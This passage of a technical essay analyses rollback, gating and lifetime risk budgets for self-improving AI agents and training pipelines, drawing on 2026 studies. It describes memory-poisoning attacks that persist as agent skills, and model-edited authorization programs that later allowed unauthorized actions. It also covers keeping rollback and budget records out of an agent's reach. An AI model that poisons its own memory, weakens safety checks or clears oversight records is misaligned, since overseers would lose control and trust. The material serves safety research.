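where $\mu$ is how often the part changes, $c$ how strongly it affects other parts, $r$ how reversible it is and $o$ how easy it is to observe. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. With Tallam's illustrative values, an agent's self-description scores 0.02, its memory 0.61 and its weights 0.90. The values aren't measurements, but the ordering seems reasonable: the description changes most often and is still the easiest part to control, because anyone can read it and put it back.

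Deleting the source of a problem can fail for a similar reason. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites SkillJack, a study of attacks that plant harmful records in an agent's memory for the agent to turn into reusable skills. After the researchers deleted the records, 80.0% of the attacks that worked through skills still succeeded. A repair therefore has to cover everything the agent derived from the source.

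### Many useful changes have no working undo

A rollback can also fail because the system didn't record enough about its state before the change. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The new configuration contains only the 60, so the system has to save the 30 before making the change. It also has to record whether the setting already existed, because undoing a new setting means deleting it.

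In one experiment, researchers asked a language model to write changes to an agent's harness for 600 tasks, and a procedure for undoing each change. They then tested the procedures from many different starting states. Of the 478 changes that improved the agent's abilities, 197 (about 41%) failed the recovery test. A gate based only on performance would have admitted all 197.

The system's recovery commands were the main limitation. The original commands could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing, and a program with access to the correct earlier state could use them to repair 48 of the 197 failures. When Sah and colleagues added commands for files, network connections and the order of processing steps, the program could repair 191. No failures came from tasks that involved only configuration settings, which is encouraging for changes like edit (a). But the experiment used a simulated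 harness and didn't include training.

Rollback is also rare in the wider literature on agents that keep memories and other lasting state. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism. It distinguishes between restoring stored information, repairing a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, which even fewer systems can do.

### The earlier version may be unsafe too

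Suppose researchers discover a new attack that makes a model reveal private data. The current checkpoint sometimes resists the attack, but an older one never does. An automatic rollback would then make the system less safe, even though the older checkpoint passed every test when the team adopted it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that check whether an action is authorised. Language models repeatedly edited the programs, often to reduce the computation they needed. One common edit was to store the fact that a user had permission and check again only when the user's access token changed. This was safe until the researchers introduced delegated permission, which someone else could revoke without changing the token.

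The programs had passed every test before the new rule. Afterwards, 22 of the 24 edited by GPT-5.6 Sol allowed unauthorised actions. The original programs, which checked permission at every request, stayed correct.

The researchers then ran 48 longer histories using search components from two existing self-improvement systems. When the system selected programs by their old scores, 22 of the 48 histories still had an unsafe program after 100 rounds of editing, although every archive contained a correct one. When it selected from the same archives using current tests, it found a correct program in all 48 histories. Six of those programs were still unsafe on a separate set of tests, so rescoring the archive solved most of the problem but missed failures that the current tests didn't cover.

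A gate can also detect a failure and leave the failed program running. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked two language models to repair 42 programs that had already failed. One model produced no acceptable repair in six cases, and the other in eight. A rule that kept the current program when every proposed repair was rejected left the unsafe program running in all 14 cases. Returning to the original program restored safety in all of them.

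The usual instruction to "reject the candidate and keep the incumbent" makes sense only when the incumbent works, so a gate also needs an instruction for when the incumbent has failed. Zhang and colleagues propose restoring an earlier version that passes the current tests, or pausing if none does. They tested the pause after another rule change had made every archived program invalid, and it prevented unsafe actions until a working repair appeared.

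The version that an agent edits next also matters. Three other language models each tried to repair programs from the same set of 42 failures. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, but only one was when they edited the original. The failed version may contain an assumption that the model keeps building on.

These safeguards preserved some of the benefit of self-improvement. In the main experiment, validated rollback ended with fully correct programs and cut their service costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing. But every history began with a program known to be correct, and a training pipeline rarely has a model like that to return to.

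### Preparing to recover

Lonkar wants rollback to be a tested procedure, with a recovery package that the team prepares in advance. For an agent, it may contain:

- the earlier configuration
- information on whether the old version can still read the agent's memory
- the versions of its tools and outside interfaces
- feature flags, which switch functions on or off, and routing settings
- the steps needed to move stored data back to its old format

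If a change affects memory, the package should also include a snapshot of the memory or a reversible way to convert it. For edit (c), a similar package would hold the old reward code, a full checkpoint from step 100, the evaluator version and the location of everything model A had written since that step.

That last item requires a record of dependencies. Gong and colleagues propose a graph that links each change to the data, skills and models derived from it. In the example, the reward edit would link to model A, model A to the 50,000 solutions, and the solutions to model B. An engineer could follow the links, quarantine whatever might be affected and test it.

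A link shows only that the problem could have spread. Model B might have learned nothing harmful from the solutions, or it might have the same fault for another reason. Gong and colleagues therefore want the record to show which models have passed a test and which have not been tested. They also suggest continuing to train or adapt a repaired system to see whether the problem returns.

Teams can rehearse a training rollback before an emergency by running a short branch, which takes little compute. They restore the checkpoint, train for a few steps and check that the loss and scores match the original run to within normal noise. If the loss jumps, the checkpoint is probably missing something. Sah and colleagues' results suggest rehearsing from unusual states too, because an undo procedure that works in one state can fail in another.

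A waiting period would limit how far a bad change can spread. For example, model A's solutions could stay out of other models' training data until its new reward had passed two weeks of tests. But waiting helps only if the fault appears before the period ends. The goblin habit began with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI removed its cause only after launching GPT-5.4, so a wait long enough to catch it would have delayed several models. Waiting makes more sense for faults that tests can reveal within days.

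Effects outside the system need compensating actions. If an agent makes a wrong payment, its operator can ask for the money back, and if it publishes a password, the operator can replace the password. Neither action reverses what happened, since someone may already have spent the money or used the password. Lonkar therefore wants the system to identify irreversible actions before anyone enables the change, and to apply stricter controls to them.

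### When rollback should be automatic

An automatic trigger works best with a signal that is quick and hard to misread. A numerical failure is a good example, because training can't continue after one. Other signals could be a score well below the reference run's at the same step, a rise in reward without a rise in correctness, or a fall in the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The trigger and the data it reads belong in the protected layer with the rest of the rollback mechanism.

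False alarms accumulate like false acceptances. If noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of one point, and a rollback starts whenever the new version is two or more points behind, a harmless change would trigger a rollback at about 2.3% of checks. Over 50 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 68%.

If the trigger requires two bad checks in a row, as in the example table for edit (a), the chance falls to about 2.5%. The real figure would be higher, because consecutive checks in a training run tend to fail together. The rule also delays a justified rollback by one check, which is acceptable for a learning-rate change but not for an agent that is deleting files.

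Each false alarm wastes computation, because the run has to repeat the steps since its last checkpoint. Frequent false alarms could also lead engineers to raise the threshold so high that the trigger misses real faults.

Slow harm is harder to handle. As with bio-creep, a trigger can detect it only by comparing each version with a fixed reference. Tallam similarly recommends tracking an agent's total departure from a baseline instead of reviewing its edits one at a time. If each change lowers a model's accuracy by 0.1 points, a trigger set at two points will fire at about the twentieth change. By then, no single change is clearly to blame. Rolling back to the start would also discard every useful change made since, so a person should probably decide what to keep.

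A rollback trigger also needs a safe version to restore. It should run the current tests on the saved versions before choosing one, and pause the system if none passes. Pausing a training run loses computing time but is otherwise fairly harmless. If people depend on a deployed system, pausing it can cause harm too, so the operator needs a fallback such as a simpler system or human staff.

### Which tiers can rely on rollback

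Low-tier changes such as edit (a) can rely on automatic rollback if the pipeline has a complete checkpoint and the model's outputs stay inside the run. If model A started writing training data for model B, even a change to model A's learning rate would be harder to reverse. A change's tier should therefore depend partly on where the model's outputs go.

A medium-tier change such as edit (b), the data filter, can rely on rollback during its canary, but an engineer should approve it before other models build on the result.

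High-tier changes need approval beforehand, but for different reasons. On an isolated branch, a change to the reward weights is about as easy to reverse as a change to the learning rate. The danger is that the fault may stay hidden until other models have learned from the results, as in the goblin case.

If edit (d) introduces a bad judge model, restoring the old judge takes seconds, but any changes the bad judge approved stay in place. If it approved twelve, someone has to rescore them all, and rejecting the third may mean discarding the nine built on top of it. Rolling back edit (e) can't recover the missing logs.

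A change that lets an agent send money, publish software or contact people also needs approval beforehand, however small the edit. The operator can restore the agent afterwards, but people outside the company will already have received whatever it sent.

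## Can a risk budget last, and what should it count?

If rollback can't undo a change, the gate's decision has to be right the first time. A lifetime error budget limits the chance of a mistake, but its tests get stricter with every attempt, which could eventually stop improvement. It may also count the wrong thing, since it treats a useless edit and a disastrous one as the same error.

### Two conditions for improving forever

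Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, sets out what a lasting budget would have to achieve. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts change $n$ if the change is unsafe, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The two conditions are

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

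If the total risk is finite, there is some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change, but that chance can be small. A total of 0.05 guarantees a chance of at least 95%, while a total of 3 made up of many small independent risks gives only about 5%. The condition on $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ rules out a gate that stays safe by rejecting everything, but any safe change counts toward it, even one that improves nothing.

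A simple case shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose a good change is never more than 100 times as likely to pass as a bad one. If a bad change passes at attempt $k$ with probability $\alpha_k$, a good one passes with probability at most $100\alpha_k$. When the $\alpha_k$ add up to 0.05, the expected number of good changes that ever pass is at most $100 \times 0.05 = 5$, even if the agent proposes only good changes forever.

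Wu and colleagues give attempt $k$ in an open-ended series a share of $0.05/[k(k+1)]$. With these shares, the gate can accept at most 3.5 good changes on average, because no attempt can have more than a 100% chance of passing. Fewer than 0.5 of these, on average, can come after the tenth attempt, however long the series runs.

### The impossibility theorem

Real tests don't usually have a fixed ratio like 100, because a stricter threshold tends to raise it. Scrivens's theorem allows for this. If safe and unsafe changes produce overlapping evidence, a standard inequality gives

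$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on the overlap. Now let the permitted risk shrink as a power of $n$, so that $\delta_n \le c/n^p$ with $p > 1$. The chance of accepting a safe change is then at most $C c^{\beta} n^{-p\beta}$, and these terms have a finite sum whenever $p\beta > 1$.

Wu and colleagues use shares that shrink roughly as $1/n^2$, so $p = 2$. If the gate's measurement follows a bell curve and safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation on average, one valid choice is $\beta = 2/3$ and $C \approx 2.7$. With $c = 0.05$, the sum is about 1.3, so the gate would accept only one or two safe changes in total.

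The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Any evidence that a safe change can produce could also come from an unsafe one.
- The overlap is not too small, in a sense that the theorem makes precise, and stays the same from step to step.
- The permitted risk falls at least as fast as a power of $n$ greater than one.
- Changes vary continuously, as edits to weights do.

Many automated changes don't meet the last assumption. Swapping one judge model for another, for example, is a choice between separate options, so the theorem may not cover it directly. The theorem also doesn't apply if people restrict the agent to a range of changes they have already checked.

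Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem in principle, because a panel whose members must all agree is still a single gate. Choosing each threshold based on past results doesn't solve it either. Scrivens acknowledges that the inequality is standard and the proof is short, and presents the pairing of the two conditions as the new part.

Budgets whose shares shrink very slowly, such as $\delta_n = 1/(n \ln^2 n)$, are an exception. The total risk is still finite, but the bound on useful acceptances is infinite, so the best possible gate might satisfy both conditions. The exception disappears if the ratio has a fixed maximum, as in the simple case, because the limit of 100 times the budget then holds no matter how the shares shrink.

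### Larger tests change the answer

Scrivens also calculates a ceiling for a finite series, which covers the slow budgets too. For $N$ changes and a total risk of $B$, the best a gate can do is divide the risk equally, which gives at most

$$U^* = N \cdot \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big)$$

useful acceptances when the measurements follow a bell curve. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Delta$ is the separation, the average difference between good and bad changes in standard deviations of the measurement. With a million changes, $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, the ceiling is about 87. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 for a gate that verifies safety and accepts half of all safe changes.

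A test with a separation of 1 is weak, though. Suppose a good change raises accuracy by five points, a bad one has no effect, and the paired result on a single problem has a standard deviation of 0.5. A test of 100 problems then has a separation of 1, and the separation grows with the square root of the number of problems. The table applies the formula to a million good changes, with the stricter total of 0.05.

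| Problems per test | Separation | Good changes accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 15,000 |
| 4,000 | 6.3 | 840,000 |

The theorem therefore applies to gates whose evidence doesn't improve. A gate can meet both conditions if its tests get larger over time. By the sample-size formula from Wu and colleagues, detecting a five-point gain with 80% power requires about 8,100 pairs of answers at the first attempt and about 37,000 at the millionth. With tests that grow this way, power stays at 80% at every attempt and the total risk never exceeds 0.05.

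Scrivens's measured examples are much less favourable. The separation was between 0.059 and 0.091 across three physical control systems, and at 0.09 the ceiling of 87 falls to about 1.6. Those gates had very little information, so the obvious remedy would be a better test.

### Accepting only what can be verified

Scrivens gets around the theorem with a gate that accepts a change only after verifying that it is safe. The gate's false acceptance rate is zero, so it uses none of the budget.

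The simplest version starts from a model or controller already shown to be safe with some margin $m$. For a robot, $m$ could be the smallest distance to any obstacle over a fixed set of journeys. If moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the robot's path by at most $Ld$, every version whose weights are less than $r = m/L$ from the original is also safe on those journeys. The gate only has to measure how far the weights have moved.

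Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, by varying 147,456 weights added to it. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the starting value. All 50 versions sampled within the permitted distance passed. But Scrivens estimated $L$ from samples and multiplied it by five, without proving that the result was high enough, and the zero error rate holds only if it was.

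A more basic limitation is that the permitted region surrounds one fixed version of the model, so the gate can accept changes forever without letting the model get far from that version. This satisfies the condition on useful acceptances, because the condition counts accepted changes, not progress. To go further, someone has to verify a new starting version, which is the demanding part. With limits on $L$ that Scrivens derives mathematically, the region has room for about 3.5 training steps in GPT-2 and 2.3 in a model the size of Qwen-7B.

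It also needs a property with a measurable margin, such as distance from an obstacle. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far a model is from deceiving its monitors. For training pipelines, the idea seems more useful for settings than for weights. For example, a team could thoroughly test a range of learning rates and let agents adjust the rate within that range.

### How quickly power falls in practice

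Wu and colleagues prove a result much like the simple case. They assume that, at every attempt, no set of test results is more than $C$ times as likely for the actual candidate as for a candidate with no effect, and that the test keeps to its permitted error rate for the no-effect candidate. The expected number of acceptances is then at most $C\delta$, where $\delta$ is the total budget, so with probability one the gate eventually stops accepting changes. Unlike Scrivens's theorem, this result holds however the shares shrink, but it needs a fixed maximum $C$ for the likelihood ratio.

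The result doesn't help predict when acceptances will stop. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, a test used up to 512 outcomes of +1 or −1, so $C = 2^{512}$. With a budget of 0.05, the limit on acceptances has 153 digits. They state that a lifetime budget doesn't by itself imply that improvement must end.

Their power calculation better illustrates the practical problem. It assumes at most 512 results and a candidate with a true gain of 0.10, so each result is +1 with probability 55%.

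| Permitted error | Power of the test used | Power of the best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at every attempt | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Lifetime budget, 1st attempt | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Lifetime budget, 10th attempt | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Lifetime budget, 40th attempt | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the weakness comes from the test, which works better for larger gains. But even the best possible test would accept this candidate only about one time in seven on the tenth attempt.

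In the simulated runs, when the largest available gain was 0.10, the gate with a lifetime budget accepted 0.32 good changes in 40 rounds, compared with 1.30 for a gate that allowed a 5% error each time. With gains of up to 0.25, the difference was much smaller, at 5.03 against 5.36. A gate with a lifetime budget therefore mainly misses small improvements, which could be a serious loss in a mature pipeline where most of the large ones have already been found.

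Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that edit their prompts, code and tools. They derive a rule for adopting changes reliably and find that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit performance. They also warn that progress may stall in practice. Wu and colleagues, in their account of this work, give two possible causes of a stall: the agent may have run out of good changes to propose, or the gate may lack the data to confirm them. Only the second cause is a problem with the budget.

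### Ways to make a budget last

The most direct response is to collect **more evidence per attempt**. For the candidate with a gain of 0.10, a simple test on about 1,700 results instead of 512 would restore 80% power at the tenth attempt. This is practical when a program can check answers quickly, but much less practical when each result takes an agent an hour.

The supply of test problems can also run out. Wu and colleagues show that a gate can keep drawing at random from one fixed pool, even if some problems repeat, but the guarantee then applies only to performance on that pool. After hundreds of decisions, an agent may have learned a lot about those problems, and its score could rise without improvement elsewhere.

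**Shared evidence** means using one test for several changes. If ten edits each add half a point, confirming one edit takes 100 times as many pairs as confirming the combined five-point gain, because the number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. Testing the ten together also uses one share of the budget instead of ten.

However, a good bundle can contain a bad edit. Nine edits that add 0.7 points each and one that removes 1.3 also give five points in total. The guarantee would still be correct, because the bundle is an improvement overall, but the harmful edit would go live. Similarly, *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that one accepted update to an agent's harness can alter several components, and that treating the update as a single unit hides which of the lasting changes matter for safety. Bundling therefore seems reasonable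 for low-tier settings and a poor choice for anything that could weaken a safeguard.

**A finite horizon**, meaning a number of attempts fixed in advance, avoids saving part of the budget for attempts that may never happen. Open-ended schedules give early attempts much larger shares, so Wu and colleagues' image-classifier run had used two-thirds of its budget after two attempts. If a team declares 40 attempts and divides a budget of 0.05 equally, each gets 0.00125. The best possible test would then accept the candidate with a gain of 0.10 about 22% of the time at every attempt, instead of 62% at the first and 4% at the fortieth.

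This suits a training run, which has a planned end. But a laboratory then starts another run, often from the model the last one produced, which raises the question of whether the new run gets a new budget.

**Renewal** is the reply that is easiest to abuse. Ten budgets of 5% allow a total risk of up to 50%, so a team that renews its budget each year can't keep claiming a lifetime limit of 5%. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any restart. Feng and colleagues used a moving window for medical software, which is at least an honest alternative because they claim a limit only for any window of 15 periods, not for the software's whole life.

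A thorough audit of the current version against a fixed reference could justify renewing the budget, if it uses new tests that played no part in earlier decisions. If the audit would miss a serious loss 1% of the time, the team could start a new budget and count that 1% against it. The promise would then cover losses still present in the current version, but not harm that a bad version may have done before the audit.

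### A useless edit and a disastrous one

An error budget counts every adopted change that isn't an improvement as one error, so a learning-rate change that makes no difference counts the same as a new judge model that lets through hundreds of dangerous answers. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses.

The alternative is to count expected harm, as Caputo and colleagues' tiers do for whole systems. The example below uses invented numbers for edits (a) and (d).

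| | Lower the learning rate | Replace the judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adopting a bad version | 2% | 0.1% |
| Cost if that happens | $10,000 of computation | $5 million of retraining |
| Charge to an error budget | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Expected loss | $200 | $5,000 |

Changing the learning rate uses twenty times as much of an error budget as changing the judge, but changing the judge uses 25 times as much of a budget that counts expected loss. A team with an error budget would use less of it by attempting fewer learning-rate changes, while a team with a loss budget would want much stronger tests of new judges.

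Expected loss seems closer to what people care about, but it depends on numbers that may be unknown. If adopting a bad judge would lose $5 million, and the chance of adopting one is between 0.001% and 1%, the expected loss is between $50 and $50,000. An error budget avoids this problem because the test's designer sets the permitted error rate instead of guessing it.

The wider field can't supply the missing numbers yet. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed every stage of risk management from planning to mitigation and found a notable lack of stable scientific consensus. Their unsolved problems include how to estimate severity and likelihood, and how to decide how much risk to accept. They also found that safety practices for the most advanced AI often don't fit established risk management, and may undermine it.

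Even when expected loss is estimated accurately, a change with a low expected loss could still cause a disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 billion has an expected loss of only $5,000. A team that cares about the worst cases would need a separate limit on the chance of any loss above a certain size.

### Budgets for data, hardware and models

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a budget of expected harm for deployed AI systems and divide it among three sources of risk:

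$$B = B^{(D)} + B^{(H)} + B^{(M)},$$

where $D$ stands for datasets, $H$ for hardware and $M$ for models and algorithms. Each source has to stay within its own limit, which is stricter than keeping the total below $B$. If every limit is 2 and the estimated risks are 3 for data, 1 for hardware and 1 for the model, the total of 5 is below 6, but the data has exceeded its limit and needs attention.

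This scheme would suit edits to training. A new data filter would use the data budget and couldn't borrow from the model budget, so one careless team couldn't use up everyone's budget. But the scheme has no separate component for the evaluator or the logs. Banerjee and Raju allow for additional components, and a training pipeline would probably need at least those two.

The risks also can't be cleanly separated. A flawed data set may do no harm until a particular training method amplifies its flaws, and which budget that harm counts against is then partly a matter of convention. Banerjee and Raju call their division an operational approximation and don't claim that the three sources are independent.

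No one can observe the amounts directly either. CENTRY treats the system as a black box and infers the three risks from its inputs and outputs. It aims to keep every risk within its limit over a chosen period with probability at least $1 - \delta$, but the guarantee depends on well-calibrated estimates and on corrective actions that work. The proposal concerns systems in use, so applying it to automated changes would extend it.

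### Weighting failures after they happen

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes a budget that counts observed failures in deployed systems. A critical failure counts as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The limit depends on the use: 1 weighted failure per 1,000 requests for critical decisions such as credit, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. The share of the budget used determines a status:

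| Budget used | Status |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Healthy |
| 50% to 80% | Elevated |
| 80% to 100% | Warning |
| Above 100% | Breached |

Warning levels are useful because they let people act before the budget runs out. But Bajaj's main example contains an error. A credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one high one. The weighted total is $3 + 2 = 5$, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the limit and falls in the healthy level. Bajaj lists it as 50% and puts it in the warning level, although even 50% would only be in the elevated level.

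The corrected figure shows a weakness in the scheme, because this credit assistant could have 16 critical failures in a month and still count as healthy. Its large number of requests keeps the failure rate low. A budget like this also never runs out for good, because it limits the rate of failure and sets no lifetime limit. Each new request allows slightly more failure, so the total harm can grow without limit.

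The weights are also too close together to correct the ranking in the learning-rate example. If a bad learning rate is a low-severity failure and a bad judge is a critical one, the learning rate is charged $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$ and the judge $0.001 \times 3 = 0.003$, so the learning rate still looks worse. A critical failure would have to count 500 times as much as a low-severity one, instead of six times, to reflect the costs in that example.

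The budget counts only the failures someone notices, which is a more serious problem for training. Bajaj describes a mistake in TRL, a widely used open-source library for reinforcement learning. A correction applied during training used an average over the whole answer instead of a separate value for each token. Training loss still fell and rewards rose as expected, so affected runs would have recorded no failures until a contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. Edit (e), which reduces logging, would likewise appear to save some of the budget because fewer failures would be noticed.

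Observed failures are still worth counting because they can show that an earlier estimate was wrong. If a team expected one bad data filter in 1,000 and has already found three in 50, it should stop trusting the estimate.

### Choices that no formula makes

Setting the total risk budget at 5% is a convention from statistics, and the proofs give no reason to prefer that figure. The right limit depends on how bad a false acceptance could be, how much the improvements are worth and who would suffer the harm. Bajaj proposes that legal, compliance, product and machine-learning staff agree on the budget before anyone selects a model. This has the same advantage as fixing a tier before seeing the results.

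**Dividing the budget among teams and tiers.** If a laboratory does 50 training runs and gives each its own budget of 5%, the chance of at least one false acceptance could be 92%. To keep the whole laboratory at 5%, each run would get 0.1%. Although this budget is 50 times smaller, the first attempt in each run would need only about 60% more pairs (about 13,000 instead of 8,100), by the sample-size formula for a five-point gain.

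Keeping one reliable record across all the teams is harder. A shared budget rewards the team that tests most carelessly, so each team probably needs its own allowance. Separate allowances for each tier would also keep a long series of harmless learning-rate trials from using up the risk reserved for new evaluators. The error budget would then account for severity without anyone having to put a number on the harm from every failure.

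**Correlated errors.** The proof for a lifetime budget holds even if errors tend to occur together, but the budget then becomes a misleading measure of the danger. If 100 bad changes each have a 0.05% chance of passing and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 4.9%, and usually only one will. If a single hidden fault makes all the tests miss bad changes together, the chance is only 0.05%, but all 100 pass at once. An error budget usually counts the chance of at least one error, and by that measure the second case is about 100 times safer, although the expected number of bad changes that pass is the same.

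Teams that use the same judge model are in this position. If the judge has a bias that nobody has measured, the individual error rates are wrong too, and the guarantee fails for every team at once. Using different evaluators for the most serious changes would reduce this risk but would take more resources.

**Who may reset it.** The budget records belong in the protected layer, where an agent can't clear them. A manager with a promising change and no budget left also has an incentive to reset the budget, so the decision should probably go to someone who doesn't benefit from the change. The record should show both the old and new totals. Wu and colleagues forbid a restart that silently resets the count, but that rule doesn't settle who may approve an open reset.

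When a risk budget is divided over an open-ended series of changes, the shares never reach zero, so the team should decide in advance when they are too small to be useful. Once they are, the team could freeze the system, accept only changes that it can verify, or let people approve changes individually. People can make mistakes too, so the changes they approve should also count against the budget.

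A freeze on changes must still allow repairs when the current version is unsafe. Part of the risk budget should therefore be reserved for emergency fixes, and a validated rollback should be possible even when the budget is spent.
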